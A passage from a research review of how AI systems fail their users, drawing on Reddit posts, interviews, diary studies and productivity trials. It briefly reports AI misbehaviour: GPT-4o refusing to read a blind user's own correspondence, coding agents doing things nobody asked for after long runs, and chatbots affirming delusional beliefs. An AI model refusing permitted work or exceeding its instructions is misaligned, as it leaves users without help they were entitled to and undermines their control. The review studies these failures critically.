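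The scale measures how close research has come to studying delegated tasks, so this does not prove that researchers neglect common problems. Unwarranted certainty had 23 items, more than any other type, and was the only one with a workshop, a tutorial and a conference track. It still scored no more than 1, because none of that work studied delegated tasks. Researchers have likewise studied several of the most common failures extensively in chatbots but hardly at all in agents. A scale based on the amount of research might well have given a different correlation.

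Idle execution is a more convincing case, because it does badly on every measure and has no agreed name. Researchers call it an "infinite agentic loop", a "semantic livelock" or simply "agent loops". Such gaps may be partly due to the choice of evidence. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) observes that most work on agent failures analyses runs on controlled benchmarks and leaves out the corrections that developers make during the work. Mittal and colleagues also accept that leaked information, though rare, deserves the attention it gets because of the damage it can do.

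### Harm from AI in 575,000 posts

Rowe and colleagues searched much more widely. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a cheap Google model, to look for posts about harm from AI in a sample from all active subreddits. They then collected 18 months of posts from the 1,000 communities where such posts were most common. About one in ten of the collected posts concerned harm, but because they chose communities with many such posts, this share doesn't measure how much harm AI does.

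Rowe and colleagues tested the filter on 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. Only 70% of the accepted posts concerned harm from AI, so roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 posts it accepted in the full collection probably don't belong. They tolerated this to miss as few relevant posts as possible, and they report a recall of 97%. That figure corresponds to one wrongly rejected post among the 50 rejected. But in the full collection, the filter rejected nine times as many posts as it accepted. If one in 50 of those 5.2 million rejections was also a mistake, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts, and its recall was nearer 80%. Both recall figures are uncertain because they rest on a single error.

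To build the taxonomy, the model extracted 1.6 million short phrases, such as "API token leaks", from summaries of the posts and merged them into 43,000 concepts. It then arranged the 20,000 most frequent concepts into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. This left out more than half of the concepts because they were rare, an odd choice for a method meant to catch emerging harms, which are usually rare at first.

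User frustration was the largest category, with 45% of posts, followed by hallucinations and other inaccuracies (16%) and psychological distress (14%). Posts could fall into several categories, and people who describe any problem tend to sound frustrated. Half of the posts about distress expressed anxiety about AI in general, such as fear for one's job. Rowe and colleagues count this anxiety as harm, but it doesn't mean that a system failed.

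Nobody verified the accounts. In one post, a programmer reports that a coding agent began discussing a project the programmer had never worked on, including its access keys and internal addresses. The poster concluded that the agent had pulled them from another customer's environment. That would be a serious breach, but language models also invent plausible keys and addresses, so the poster may have seen an ordinary hallucination. Rowe and colleagues accept that posts are only "noisy traces" of harm, and recommend using them to decide what to investigate. Complaints appear within days of a product change, so they could give regulators an early warning.

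### What users add to the experts' list, and what they leave out

Expert lists of AI risks come mainly from academic literature. Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit taxonomy with a well-known one, the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has 24 types of risk. Two researchers judged that the Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 of these types, partly covered eight and missed three.

The three missing risks were the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Some posts discussed these subjects, but too few to warrant a category. The Reddit taxonomy covers other risks only partly. It includes cyberattacks but not weapons development, and opaque platforms but not the difficulty of interpreting what happens inside a model. One would expect these gaps in posts by people writing about their own lives. Over 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing,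 and few people can trace a higher electricity bill or a shift in political power to a particular chatbot.

In the other direction, Rowe and colleagues list four harms that they found in the posts but not in MIT's taxonomy:

- Delivery drivers and other gig workers complain about opaque algorithms that set their pay.
- Some users opt out of having their data used for training, then find that an update has switched the setting back.
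- Employees describe the extra work that follows when managers impose AI tools that aren't ready.
- Users grieve when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion.

The first three are better described as detailed versions of risks MIT already lists. Rowe and colleagues themselves match the gig workers' complaints to unequal performance and declining job quality, the complaints about training data to the devaluation of human effort, and the subcategory that includes premature adoption at work to competitive dynamics. The detail is still useful because someone who wants to fix an opt-out setting learns little from the phrase "devaluation of human effort".

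MIT's taxonomy has no category for grief over lost AI companions. This grief accounts for 8,477 posts, or 1.5%, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. A benchmark would probably miss this harm, because users can grieve for the old model even when the new one scores higher on every test.

### How the choice of community shapes the result

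In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) studied a subreddit for users of the companion app Replika from 2017 to the start of 2021, before such apps generally used large language models. They sorted complaints into four types: technical faults, scripted or odd language, failure to understand context, and lost progress. Lost progress was the rarest, with 866 records, but they judge it perhaps the most painful. After an update in December 2020 wiped what users' companions had learned about them, the number of posts tripled, and some users wrote as if someone had died.

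The study's numbers are less reliable than this episode. Nearly half of its 14,081 records contain "intimacy language", such as "I love" or "relationship", which Vidler and Middleweek treat as a central finding. But containing such language was one of the ways a record could qualify for the collection. Their figures imply that about 8,000 records describe an error, and that 976 of those, or 12%, also contain intimacy language. The program also matched strings of letters regardless of meaning, so a search for "erp", short for erotic role play, would also pick up "interpret". Vidler and Middleweek recommend checking the keywords against posts coded by people, which they have not yet done.

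Other studies of companion users give very different impressions, largely because they select posts differently. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a community for people with AI partners, classed 25.4% of posts as reporting a clear net benefit and 3.0% as reporting clear net harm. Rowe and colleagues' filter selects for harm, so it would discard most of the positive posts. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) searched dozens of subreddits for people who disclosed a romance with an AI, and found that discussion had moved over time from intimacy towards technical problems and the companies' rules. For *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) searched communities devoted to companions using terms that favoured posts about the writer's own bot, but only 45% of the posts collected were about the writer's own bot.

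Reddit's users are also younger, better educated, and more often male and American than the public. Other groups' problems still appear, including those of gig workers, but delivery drivers have busy English-language forums. Workers without such forums could suffer the same treatment and never appear in the data.

In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported on GitHub, where developers publish code and track faults. People can download these models and run them themselves. The program crashed in 61.1% of the cases, and in 33.9% it ran but produced wrong, garbled or repetitive output. About 45% of all the failures came from the surrounding software and hardware, such as incompatible versions of a library, and another 25% came from the user's settings.

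Benchmark scores don't reflect this kind of failure, because the people running the test get the model working before they start. For a small company that wants to run its own model, installation may be the main obstacle. But people go to GitHub when software crashes. Someone who gets a confident wrong answer about tax law is unlikely to file a report there, so the 61.1% figure applies to GitHub reports rather than everyday use. The reports also date from before late April 2025, and 449 of them concern Qwen. Their advantage over Reddit posts is that many include error logs and replies from the developers, which Yu and colleagues used to confirm that a failure had occurred and usually to identify its cause.

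### Language models as coders

Yu and colleagues coded the reports by hand because they worried that a language model would force unfamiliar failures into familiar categories and struggle to piece together a diagnosis from scattered logs and long discussions. Two people labelled each report independently, with a kappa above 0.92. Agreement was probably this high partly because it is easier to establish whether a program crashed than whether an agent exceeded its role.

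The other studies show that the worry has some basis, and that a newer model doesn't necessarily help. When Mittal and colleagues tried GPT-5.5 on their validation posts, it did worse than the older GPT-5.1, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.54. This isn't a fair comparison, because they had set up their method around the older model. Still, researchers who switch models halfway through a long project could mistake a change in how the posts are coded for a change in users' complaints.

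Using several models is another possible safeguard. Fabes had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek code 5,504 posts separately and usually took the majority answer. All three agreed on the main topic for only 49.3% of posts, and on whether the post concerned the writer's own bot for 59.8%. Average kappas ranged from 0.47 to 0.60. In a trial on 125 posts, many chosen because the models had disagreed, the models' codes matched Fabes's own about 87% of the time. That is encouraging, but Fabes also wrote the codebook, and a second person might have read the posts differently.

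People find some of these judgements hard too. In Rowe and colleagues' study, two researchers checked the categories that Gemini had assigned to 60 posts, and their verdicts matched each other 71.7% of the time (kappa 0.31). After discussion, they accepted 89.2% of the model's labels. They may have been more lenient than if they had coded the posts from scratch, because they could already see the labels.

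A researcher who doubts a new category can read its posts to see whether they describe something real. Counts and trends are harder to check, because reading all 575,000 posts at one minute each would take one person nearly five years of full-time work.

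## Interviews with users

Interviewers can reach people who would never complain about an AI system online, and ask how they worked around a problem and what trouble it caused them later.

### Four kinds of interview

In an open interview, the researcher asks broad questions and lets the person decide what matters. This suits early work, when nobody has a list of failures yet. But people leave out what they have grown used to. Someone who always gives a chatbot one paragraph at a time, because it once garbled a longer text, may no longer think of the limit on length as a problem.

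A critical-incident interview reconstructs one event step by step. The psychologist John Flanagan set out the method in 1954, after wartime research on American aircrew. An interview about an AI incident covers what the person was trying to do, what they typed, when they first suspected trouble and what happened next. The record of the tenant's chat about her broken heating ends when she copies the letter, but an interviewer who asked what happened next would hear about the three weeks in the cold. The method only works for incidents that people noticed and can recall. Mittal and colleagues concluded from their survey of 73 agent users that people forget many failures.

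In a think-aloud session, a person says what they are thinking while they use the system. This captures confusion before they forget it, as well as requests they consider but never send, which don't appear in logs. But people who know someone is watching may check answers more carefully than usual, and the session ends before any consequences appear.

Researchers have also used this method to study how ordinary users search for harmful behaviour. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) collected 15 cases in which users had investigated bias in systems they used daily, such as image cropping, machine translation and credit scoring. Expert auditors had failed to detect many such problems, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). DeVos and colleagues (2022) used think-aloud interviews, diaries and workshops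 to investigate why users did better. They found that discussing results with others helped people make sense of what they saw. They also found that people's own experience of prejudice guided where they looked, which means that the problems a group finds depend heavily on who is in it.

The fourth kind is an interview based on a saved transcript. The transcript records what the user and the system wrote, and the user explains what they meant and what they did afterwards. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on chat logs from people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. One user kept pasting the same message into new conversations to preserve a chatbot's personality, and the chatbot replied that the user had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". The log preserves the exact words, which the user might misremember, but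 only the user or someone close to them could say how the belief affected their life outside the chats.

### Developers who supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They let the developers explain what overseeing an agent meant to them, then asked what they did before, during and after the agent's work.

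One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it, and hours later made a different one. Another said that after 30 minutes to an hour, agents started doing things nobody had asked for. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so a third developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions, and start again.

Much of what the interviews add is about how developers try to prevent such failures. Developers cut tasks into small pieces, listed things the agent must never delete, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. If this works, the log shows only a success. The extra work can also come later. One developer spent a long time finding their way around code they had not written to make a very small change, such as a different font size. After each correction by the agent, developers felt they had to review everything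 again.

Benchmarks of the time already exposed some of these problems, including agents' memory problems and their trouble following complex instructions. SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, checks whether a program passes its tests after the agent has changed it, but it doesn't measure how long a person needs to understand the result.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 used agents regularly, so the interviews leave out people who had given up on them. Some developers also admitted to shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent had followed its plan or that code was correct because it passed its tests. Their accounts would not include errors that these shortcuts hid.

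*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports 30-minute interviews with 12 people about times when they had carried on with a task while paying little attention to the AI's output. People can describe these moments and explain why they stopped checking, but they can't list the errors they missed.

### Blind users of image descriptions

Blind people use AI apps to describe photos of things they can't see, such as food packaging or the controls on an oven. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reviews the interview studies that preceded its own diary study. For one of these, Xie and colleagues interviewed long-term users of Be My AI, who relied on it for choosing clothes, parenting and social media. These users complained that its descriptions were long-winded, missed details and included things that weren't in the picture.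 The app also had trouble with dials on household appliances. Blurry and dark photos caused many of the problems, and blind people often take such photos because they can't check the image.

Alharbi and colleagues found that users checked descriptions with their other senses or asked a sighted person. A user who needs a sighted person to confirm a description has not gained the independence they wanted from the app, even when the description is correct.

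Models did better on image captioning benchmarks, where systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 often came close to descriptions written by people. Both findings can be true, because a good general caption may omit the one detail the user needs, such as the number a dial points to. Since 2018, one benchmark has used questions and photos, including blurry ones, that blind people submitted through an app called VizWiz. But it scores short answers, so a model can't lose points for burying the answer in a long description.

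Interviews also miss errors that users don't notice, such as a wrong cooking time that sounds as plausible as the right one.

### Psychological harm

The most detailed early study of psychological harm from chatbots, *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024), used a written survey with questions like those in a critical-incident interview. The participants were 283 people who had lived experience of mental health problems and had been negatively affected by a chatbot. Each described up to three episodes, including the circumstances, what the chatbot did and how it affected them. From 290 usable accounts, the researchers identified 19 harmful behaviours, 21 effects and 15 kinds of personal context, which they then discussed in workshops with seven people who also had lived experience.

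In one account, a participant asked about the symptoms and causes of genetic diseases, and the chatbot responded with distressing personal material about patients. In another, a chatbot gave potentially harmful diet plans to someone with an eating disorder. About half of the episodes (51%) interfered with the person's daily activities. The effects lasted a few days in 34.1% of cases, a few weeks in 27.6%, and a year or more in 7.6%. Because everyone in the study had already been harmed, these figures don't measure how often chatbots cause harm.

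Chandra and colleagues are right that benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K miss these experiences, but the criticism is a little unfair because those benchmarks test knowledge and mathematics. By 2024 researchers had tests for toxic, biased and false text that would have caught some of the 19 behaviours. Those tests would be more likely to miss answers that are harmful because of who receives them. For example, a diet plan might be harmless for most people who ask for one but harmful for someone with an eating disorder. To catch this, a test author would have to include the disorder in the task, and a real user may never have mentioned it to the chatbot.

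Some people who have been harmed can't give a useful account, or any account. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, some from users and others from people who knew them. Loss of insight, where a person can't recognise that something is wrong with their thinking, featured in 40.5% of the reports. A person in that state might tell an interviewer about a discovery rather than a failure. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four described a death by suicide. Researchers who interview only users will miss the worst outcomes, so they also need to speak to relatives and friends, though relatives may not know what the chatbot wrote.

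### When a model asks the questions

Interviews take so much time that most studies are small. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, began using Claude to conduct interviews. In a first test, Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each (Anthropic, 2025). Claude drafted the questions, researchers edited them, and Claude asked follow-up questions based on each person's answers. In December 2025, the company invited Claude users to take part in a larger study. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 interviews, conducted in one week across 159 countries and in 70 languages.

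When asked what they didn't want from AI, people most often raised unreliability, such as invented facts and citations (26.7%). In a broader search of the interviews, 37% of people mentioned unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and 79% of them had encountered it themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered it. People in healthcare, law, finance and government brought up AI and decision-making at almost twice the average rate. Benchmarks already tested for invented facts, but the interviews showed who worries about them and that checking answers can use up the time AI was supposed to save.

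These percentages are not failure rates, because interviewees were asked how AI could develop in ways that would conflict with their hopes or values. They could mention future dangers and leave out an error from the day before. The interviews also started with people's hopes for AI and included only active Claude users, so they missed people who had stopped using AI after a bad experience.

Follow-up questions also let people expand on a short first answer, which questionnaires seldom allow. For example, some people said they wanted to automate their email and, when asked why, explained that they wanted more time with their families. An interviewer that works in 70 languages can reach people whom English-speaking researchers would not.

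The losses from using an AI interviewer are harder to measure. It can't hear hesitation or see a face, and participants may answer differently when an AI system asks them about AI. In the first test, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interview at least 5 out of 7, but people can enjoy an interview that misses what matters. Qualitative researchers writing for Social Science Space (2026) doubt that a model without lived experience can connect with people well enough to understand their worlds.

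AI interviewers may miss failures if they don't notice when a user's casual remark matters more than the next planned question. Scott reports in *AI can run 80,000 interviews. It can't tell you what users meant* that the consultancy NN/Group watched ten researchers use AI interviewers and judged the tools suitable for scripted interviews but not yet for looser ones. This evidence is thin and second-hand. A better test would randomly assign similar users to a human or an AI interviewer and compare the failures each uncovered.

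Anthropic also compared people's descriptions of their AI use with records of actual use. In the first test, 65% of participants said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks rather than doing the tasks for them. In an earlier analysis of Claude conversations, only 47% of tasks involved this kind of collaboration. The first figure is a share of people and the second a share of tasks, and they come from different groups of users, so the gap doesn't by itself show that people exaggerate their own part in the work. The privacy terms for later interviews let Anthropic combine a participant's answers with summaries of their Claude usage, which could make the comparison fairer.

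### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

A trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how wrong users can be about AI's effect on their own work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

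| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it took 80.

The measured result also relied on the developers' own reports, because they recorded how long they spent on each task. They were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. Judging that requires knowing how long the same task would have taken without AI, and nobody experiences both versions. An interviewer can reasonably ask what happened during a task, but should put much less trust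 in answers about how much time AI saved overall.

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

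Interviews and notes helped explain the recordings. Developers said that the AI lacked undocumented knowledge of the project, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay to keep older software working. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the changes away and did the work by hand. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might be why the work felt faster even though it was slower, but Becker and colleagues consider the evidence for this unclear. They also caution that they often asked targeted questions to test their early ideas, which may have biased the answers.

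Coding benchmarks of the time would have missed much of the problem. In preliminary tests, agents could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the required style. An automatic check of the core function would pass such work, even though the developer would still have to finish it.

The 19% figure applies to early-2025 tools and to experts working on large, familiar projects, so it should not be used to describe current AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

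This time, developers' answers revealed a flaw in the measurement. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others declined to take part at all, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR concluded that the trial probably underestimated the benefit of AI, and that developers were likely faster with it by early 2026. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial also describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

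METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for three questions about the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

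The other approach uses records of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to early results from Anthropic (2026), newer models save considerably more time than older ones. The approach avoids asking developers to judge their own speed, but Claude has to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Its estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers, which suggests that it ranks tasks by length reasonably well. But estimates that were always twice the true time would correlate just as well and would greatly exaggerate the savings.

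## Diary studies

In a diary study, participants describe each use of a system while they still remember it clearly. The most useful diaries also include the prompt, photo or transcript, so researchers can check the system's answer as well as the participant's opinion of it.

### What a diary adds and what it costs

A diary entry written within minutes of a failure relies less on memory than an interview months later. It also records what the person thought before they learned how things turned out.

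Keeping a diary takes effort, and some participants skip entries or drop out. Ojewale and colleagues encouraged their 26 students to report at least one ChatGPT conversation a day for two weeks, which would have produced 364 reports, but they received 206. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gave blind people an app that describes photos and had it send daily reminders, but 105 of the 551 entries were incomplete. Random gaps do little harm, but a diary may miss failures that happen under pressure, because someone rushing for a train probably won't stop to fill in a form about a sign the app has just misread.

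Participants also choose what to record, and recording it may change how they behave. A daily target can prompt uses that would not otherwise have happened, and a question about trust after every answer may make people more suspicious than usual. Diaries also end on a fixed date. The tenant with the broken heating would have recorded her chatbot's letter as a success, and a two-week diary would have ended before her three weeks without heating were over.

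### Blind users and the answers they could not check

For their diary study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built an app called VisionPal, which 20 blind and low-vision people used for two weeks between October and December 2024. When a participant took a photo, OpenAI's GPT-4o described it in one sentence. The participant could ask follow-up questions, then rated the exchange and noted where they were and what they had wanted to know. The app saved the photo and the whole conversation. Participants asked 626 follow-up questions across 375 of the 551 entries.

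The researchers compared each description with its photo. A description scored 3 if it contained no false details, 2 if it contained one, and 1 if it contained more. The average score was 2.9, and 92% of descriptions scored 3.

The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. The researchers set aside 77 questions that nobody could have answered from the photo, which left 549.

| Response to the question | Number | Share |
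|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but with nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| No answer (refusal, technical fault or question ignored) | 81 | 14.8% |

The two rows with false information add up to 22.2% of the total, which includes questions that got no answer. Among the 468 answers, the error rate was 26%. The most common questions asked the app to read text or graphics, and 34.6% of these got false information, or 46% if we leave out the ones that got no answer.

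Most of these errors were hard to notice. The app gave wrong addresses and cooking times, and it misread medicine doses, for example confusing 100 mg with 200 mg.

Participants rated their trust in the app's information at 3.76 out of 5 on average, where 4 meant "trustworthy", and their satisfaction at 4.13. These averages cover all completed entries, including those without follow-up questions, so they don't measure how much people trusted the wrong answers. The low ratings are more informative, because they typically came from people who had discovered an error. One man got the wrong seat number from the app and found out while boarding a plane. Another participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The app said it didn't, but a friend who was there could see the mould, a check that someone asking about a bottle of pills while alone at home wouldn't have.

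Saved photos let researchers find errors that participants can't see to report. Suppose a blind participant asks for the strength of a tablet, hears "200 mg", and gives the answer the highest trust rating. If the diary kept only her ratings, researchers would count the answer as a success. With the photo, a sighted researcher can read "100 mg" on the label and record a failure.

A captioning benchmark would also miss this failure, in its case because it scores only the description. GPT-4o did very well at describing images, which was the first step in VisionPal. Its errors came in the second step, when people asked about details that mattered to them. A benchmark could include such questions, and some do, but its author would still have to decide how many should be about pill bottles and how many about the colour of a shirt. The diary helps with that decision because it shows how often people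 asked each kind of question. Of the 549 questions, 156 were about reading text or graphics and only 21 were about finding an object.

Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on whose standard one applies. GPT-4o declined to answer 59 questions, often because it treated the content as sensitive. It read one participant a letter that contained details of his salary but refused to read similar correspondence for another. A privacy test might score the refusal as correct, but it is a failure for a blind person who wants to read their own post in private and may otherwise have to show the letter to a neighbour.

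The researchers could check answers only against the photo, so they excluded questions they couldn't answer from it. But GPT-4o still gave confident answers when text was unreadable, and a confident guess about an illegible label is arguably the worst failure. After coding two diaries together, the researchers divided up the rest, and one of them reviewed all the codes. This makes the coding more consistent but doesn't show how often independent coders would have agreed.

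The participants were all experienced users of such apps, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app's information alone, so they may have been more careful than people usually are. Even so, one participant said she had gradually stopped checking the answers as she kept getting correct ones. The error rates are for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and shouldn't be used to describe current models, although Kelly and colleagues found in late 2026 that visual perception was still the main source of errors for the best models on everyday questions.

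### The same team's earlier study

The design came from a diary study the team ran before such apps used large language models. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) gave 16 blind and low-vision people an app based on an older Microsoft image model, which described photos but couldn't answer questions about them. Over 316 entries, satisfaction averaged 2.76 out of 5 and trust 2.43 out of 4.

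The later paper compares the two studies' accuracy scores, 1.96 out of 3 for the old model and 2.9 for GPT-4o. The models clearly improved, but the scores measure different things. In the first study, a description earned 3 points if it mostly matched what a sighted person would see, so it could lose points for leaving things out. In the second, it lost points only for false details, so a one-sentence description of "a kitchen sink" that left out the dirty dishes could still get full marks. The rise in satisfaction from 2.76 to 4.13 is a fairer comparison because both studies used the same five-point scale, though with different participants.

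Omissions can matter as much as false details. One woman wanted to enter a chapel only if nobody else was there. The description didn't mention any people, so she concluded that the chapel was empty. If someone had been sitting at the back, the omission would not have counted as an error under the later study's scoring.

In 38 of the first study's diary entries (12%), participants photographed things they already knew about to see how the app would do. Gonzalez and colleagues call these "tester photos". One man tried the app on his kitchen sink and was disappointed when it missed the dishes and cutlery. Tester photos would distort estimates of normal use, but they are also some of the few entries in which a blind participant could reliably catch a mistake.

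### Students' reports on ChatGPT

Ojewale and colleagues also kept full transcripts, but they counted only failures that the student had signalled, so they used the transcripts to work out why a conversation had fallen short. They did not count an error that the student missed or didn't mind, even if it was plain from the transcript.

Students submitted their reports through a browser extension called MonitrLLM. Of the 206 reports, 12 were unusable because their links to the conversations no longer worked. The other 194 came from 25 students. The 45 failures fell into six types.

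| Type of failure | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Misread or badly framed request | 15 | 2.80 |
| Dissatisfaction without a clear cause | 11 | 3.18 |
| Repeated attempts without a usable result | 10 | 2.60 |
| Factual error or invented information | 7 | 3.57 |
| Refusal or missing capability | 1 | 4.00 |
| Missing or unsuitable sources | 1 | 4.00 |

In one conversation, ChatGPT misread the request and "talked in circles" about a coding problem until the student left to solve it alone. In another, which produced no usable result, it kept supplying new commands when the student wanted small changes to the old ones. The student eventually switched to a different programming language.

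Students rated conversations with factual errors higher than the three more common types, probably because they had noticed only some of the errors. One student wrote 16 follow-up messages and gave the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Without that note, the conversation would have looked long and productive, and the student could write it only because they knew enough to spot the mistakes. The count of seven is therefore a minimum, and it is very weak evidence of how often ChatGPT gave these students false information.

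In the eleven conversations without a clear cause, students said that the result was generic or still sounded like AI, and the researchers couldn't find a more specific fault in the transcript. A short interview might have revealed the cause in many of these cases.

Students reported failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-up messages and in 12.0% of those with a single exchange. They sent an average of 6.1 messages in failed conversations and 3.1 in the others. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that a long conversation is a sign of difficulty rather than engagement.

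Follow-up messages are only a partial guide to failure. People who get a good answer the first time often have no reason to write again, so follow-up messages are probably more often a result of failure than a cause. The type of task also matters. Coding conversations had the highest rate of follow-up (80%) and nearly the highest rate of failure (32%, or 8 out of 25). Most importantly, 70% of the conversations with follow-up messages did not fail by the students' own standard. If a company used follow-up messages to detect failures automatically, most of its alarms would be false. It would also miss every user who accepted a wrong answer and left.

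Comparisons between types of work are even less certain. The failure rate was 30.0% in the 100 academic conversations and 21.7% in the 60 personal ones, but with samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Because the students chose what to submit, the failure rate could be too high or too low. A student might report a frustrating session to complain about it or leave it out because they were fed up. The researchers also told students not to submit private conversations, so the study would have missed most failures involving health or relationships. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also capturing a random sample of conversations, with participants' permission, and comparing the two failure rates. That would be an improvement, but someone would still have to ask participants what they had wanted from the conversations they hadn't submitted.

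### Speech recognition: the size of a gap and its effects

Two earlier studies of speech recognition show how well a diary can complement error rates. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words spoken. If a ten-word message comes out with two wrong words and one missing, its error rate is 0.3.

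The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and all five systems showed a large gap. If an error rate above 0.5 makes a transcript unusable, 23% of the clips from Black speakers had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers.

The gap was just as wide when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Koenecke and colleagues therefore attribute it to the part of the software that interprets sounds, rather than to vocabulary or grammar. But the two groups' recordings came from separate research projects, so differences in sound quality could account for some of the gap.

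The results from Rochester, New York, suggest that dialect matters too. In a sample of clips, Black speakers there used fewer features of African American Vernacular English than those in the other two places studied. The median error rate for their speech was 0.20, close to the 0.15 and 0.18 for the two groups of white speakers.

In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) studied what it is like to use voice technology every day, which the error rates don't measure. The study followed 30 African American users over two weeks. For five days, participants logged their uses of the technology as they happened, with ratings and one-minute videos. They then described a bad experience and re-created it on camera.

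One participant's phone called the wrong person, which led to an awkward conversation. Another participant dictated a message that came out with the opposite meaning and wasted a lot of someone else's time. When errors occurred, 77% of participants felt frustrated and about half felt angry. Of the 30 participants, 28 said they changed the way they spoke so that the software would understand them. One objected to having to change "how I speak and who I am" to use it.

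This adaptation can also skew companies' own data. If people drop their usual dialect when they talk to a voice assistant, it makes fewer mistakes, and its records understate the gap. The interviews that Koenecke and colleagues used avoid this problem because the speakers were talking to another person.

The diary study can't show how common these experiences are. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 1,865 people and selected participants only from those who already believed that errors happened because of the way they spoke, so it isn't surprising that nearly all the participants had tried speaking differently. The study also had no white participants for comparison, and anyone might be annoyed when a phone calls the wrong person. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this.

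Each study makes up for a weakness in the other. The measured gap is good evidence that participants were right to suspect unequal treatment in general, though it can't show that dialect caused any particular error. The diary study shows that an error rate of 0.35 burdens users in ways the rate doesn't measure, such as by making them monitor their own speech.

### What later research has found

Later research has included more groups of users. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) used questionnaires and interviews, rather than a diary, with 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast, including African American, Caribbean and Native American participants. More than half (53.5%) reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion as one of their problems with voice technology. When the software failed to understand them, 83% repeated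 themselves and about half stopped using it. All participants had said they regularly used voice technology, so stopping must often have meant giving up on one task or device.

Many participants knew that the software hadn't been designed for people like them but still blamed themselves when it failed, a reaction neither earlier study had explored in much depth. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," one said. People who blame themselves for a failure are unlikely to report it to the company. Liang and Wassink had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, so their percentages don't show how much of this frustration is specific to these communities.

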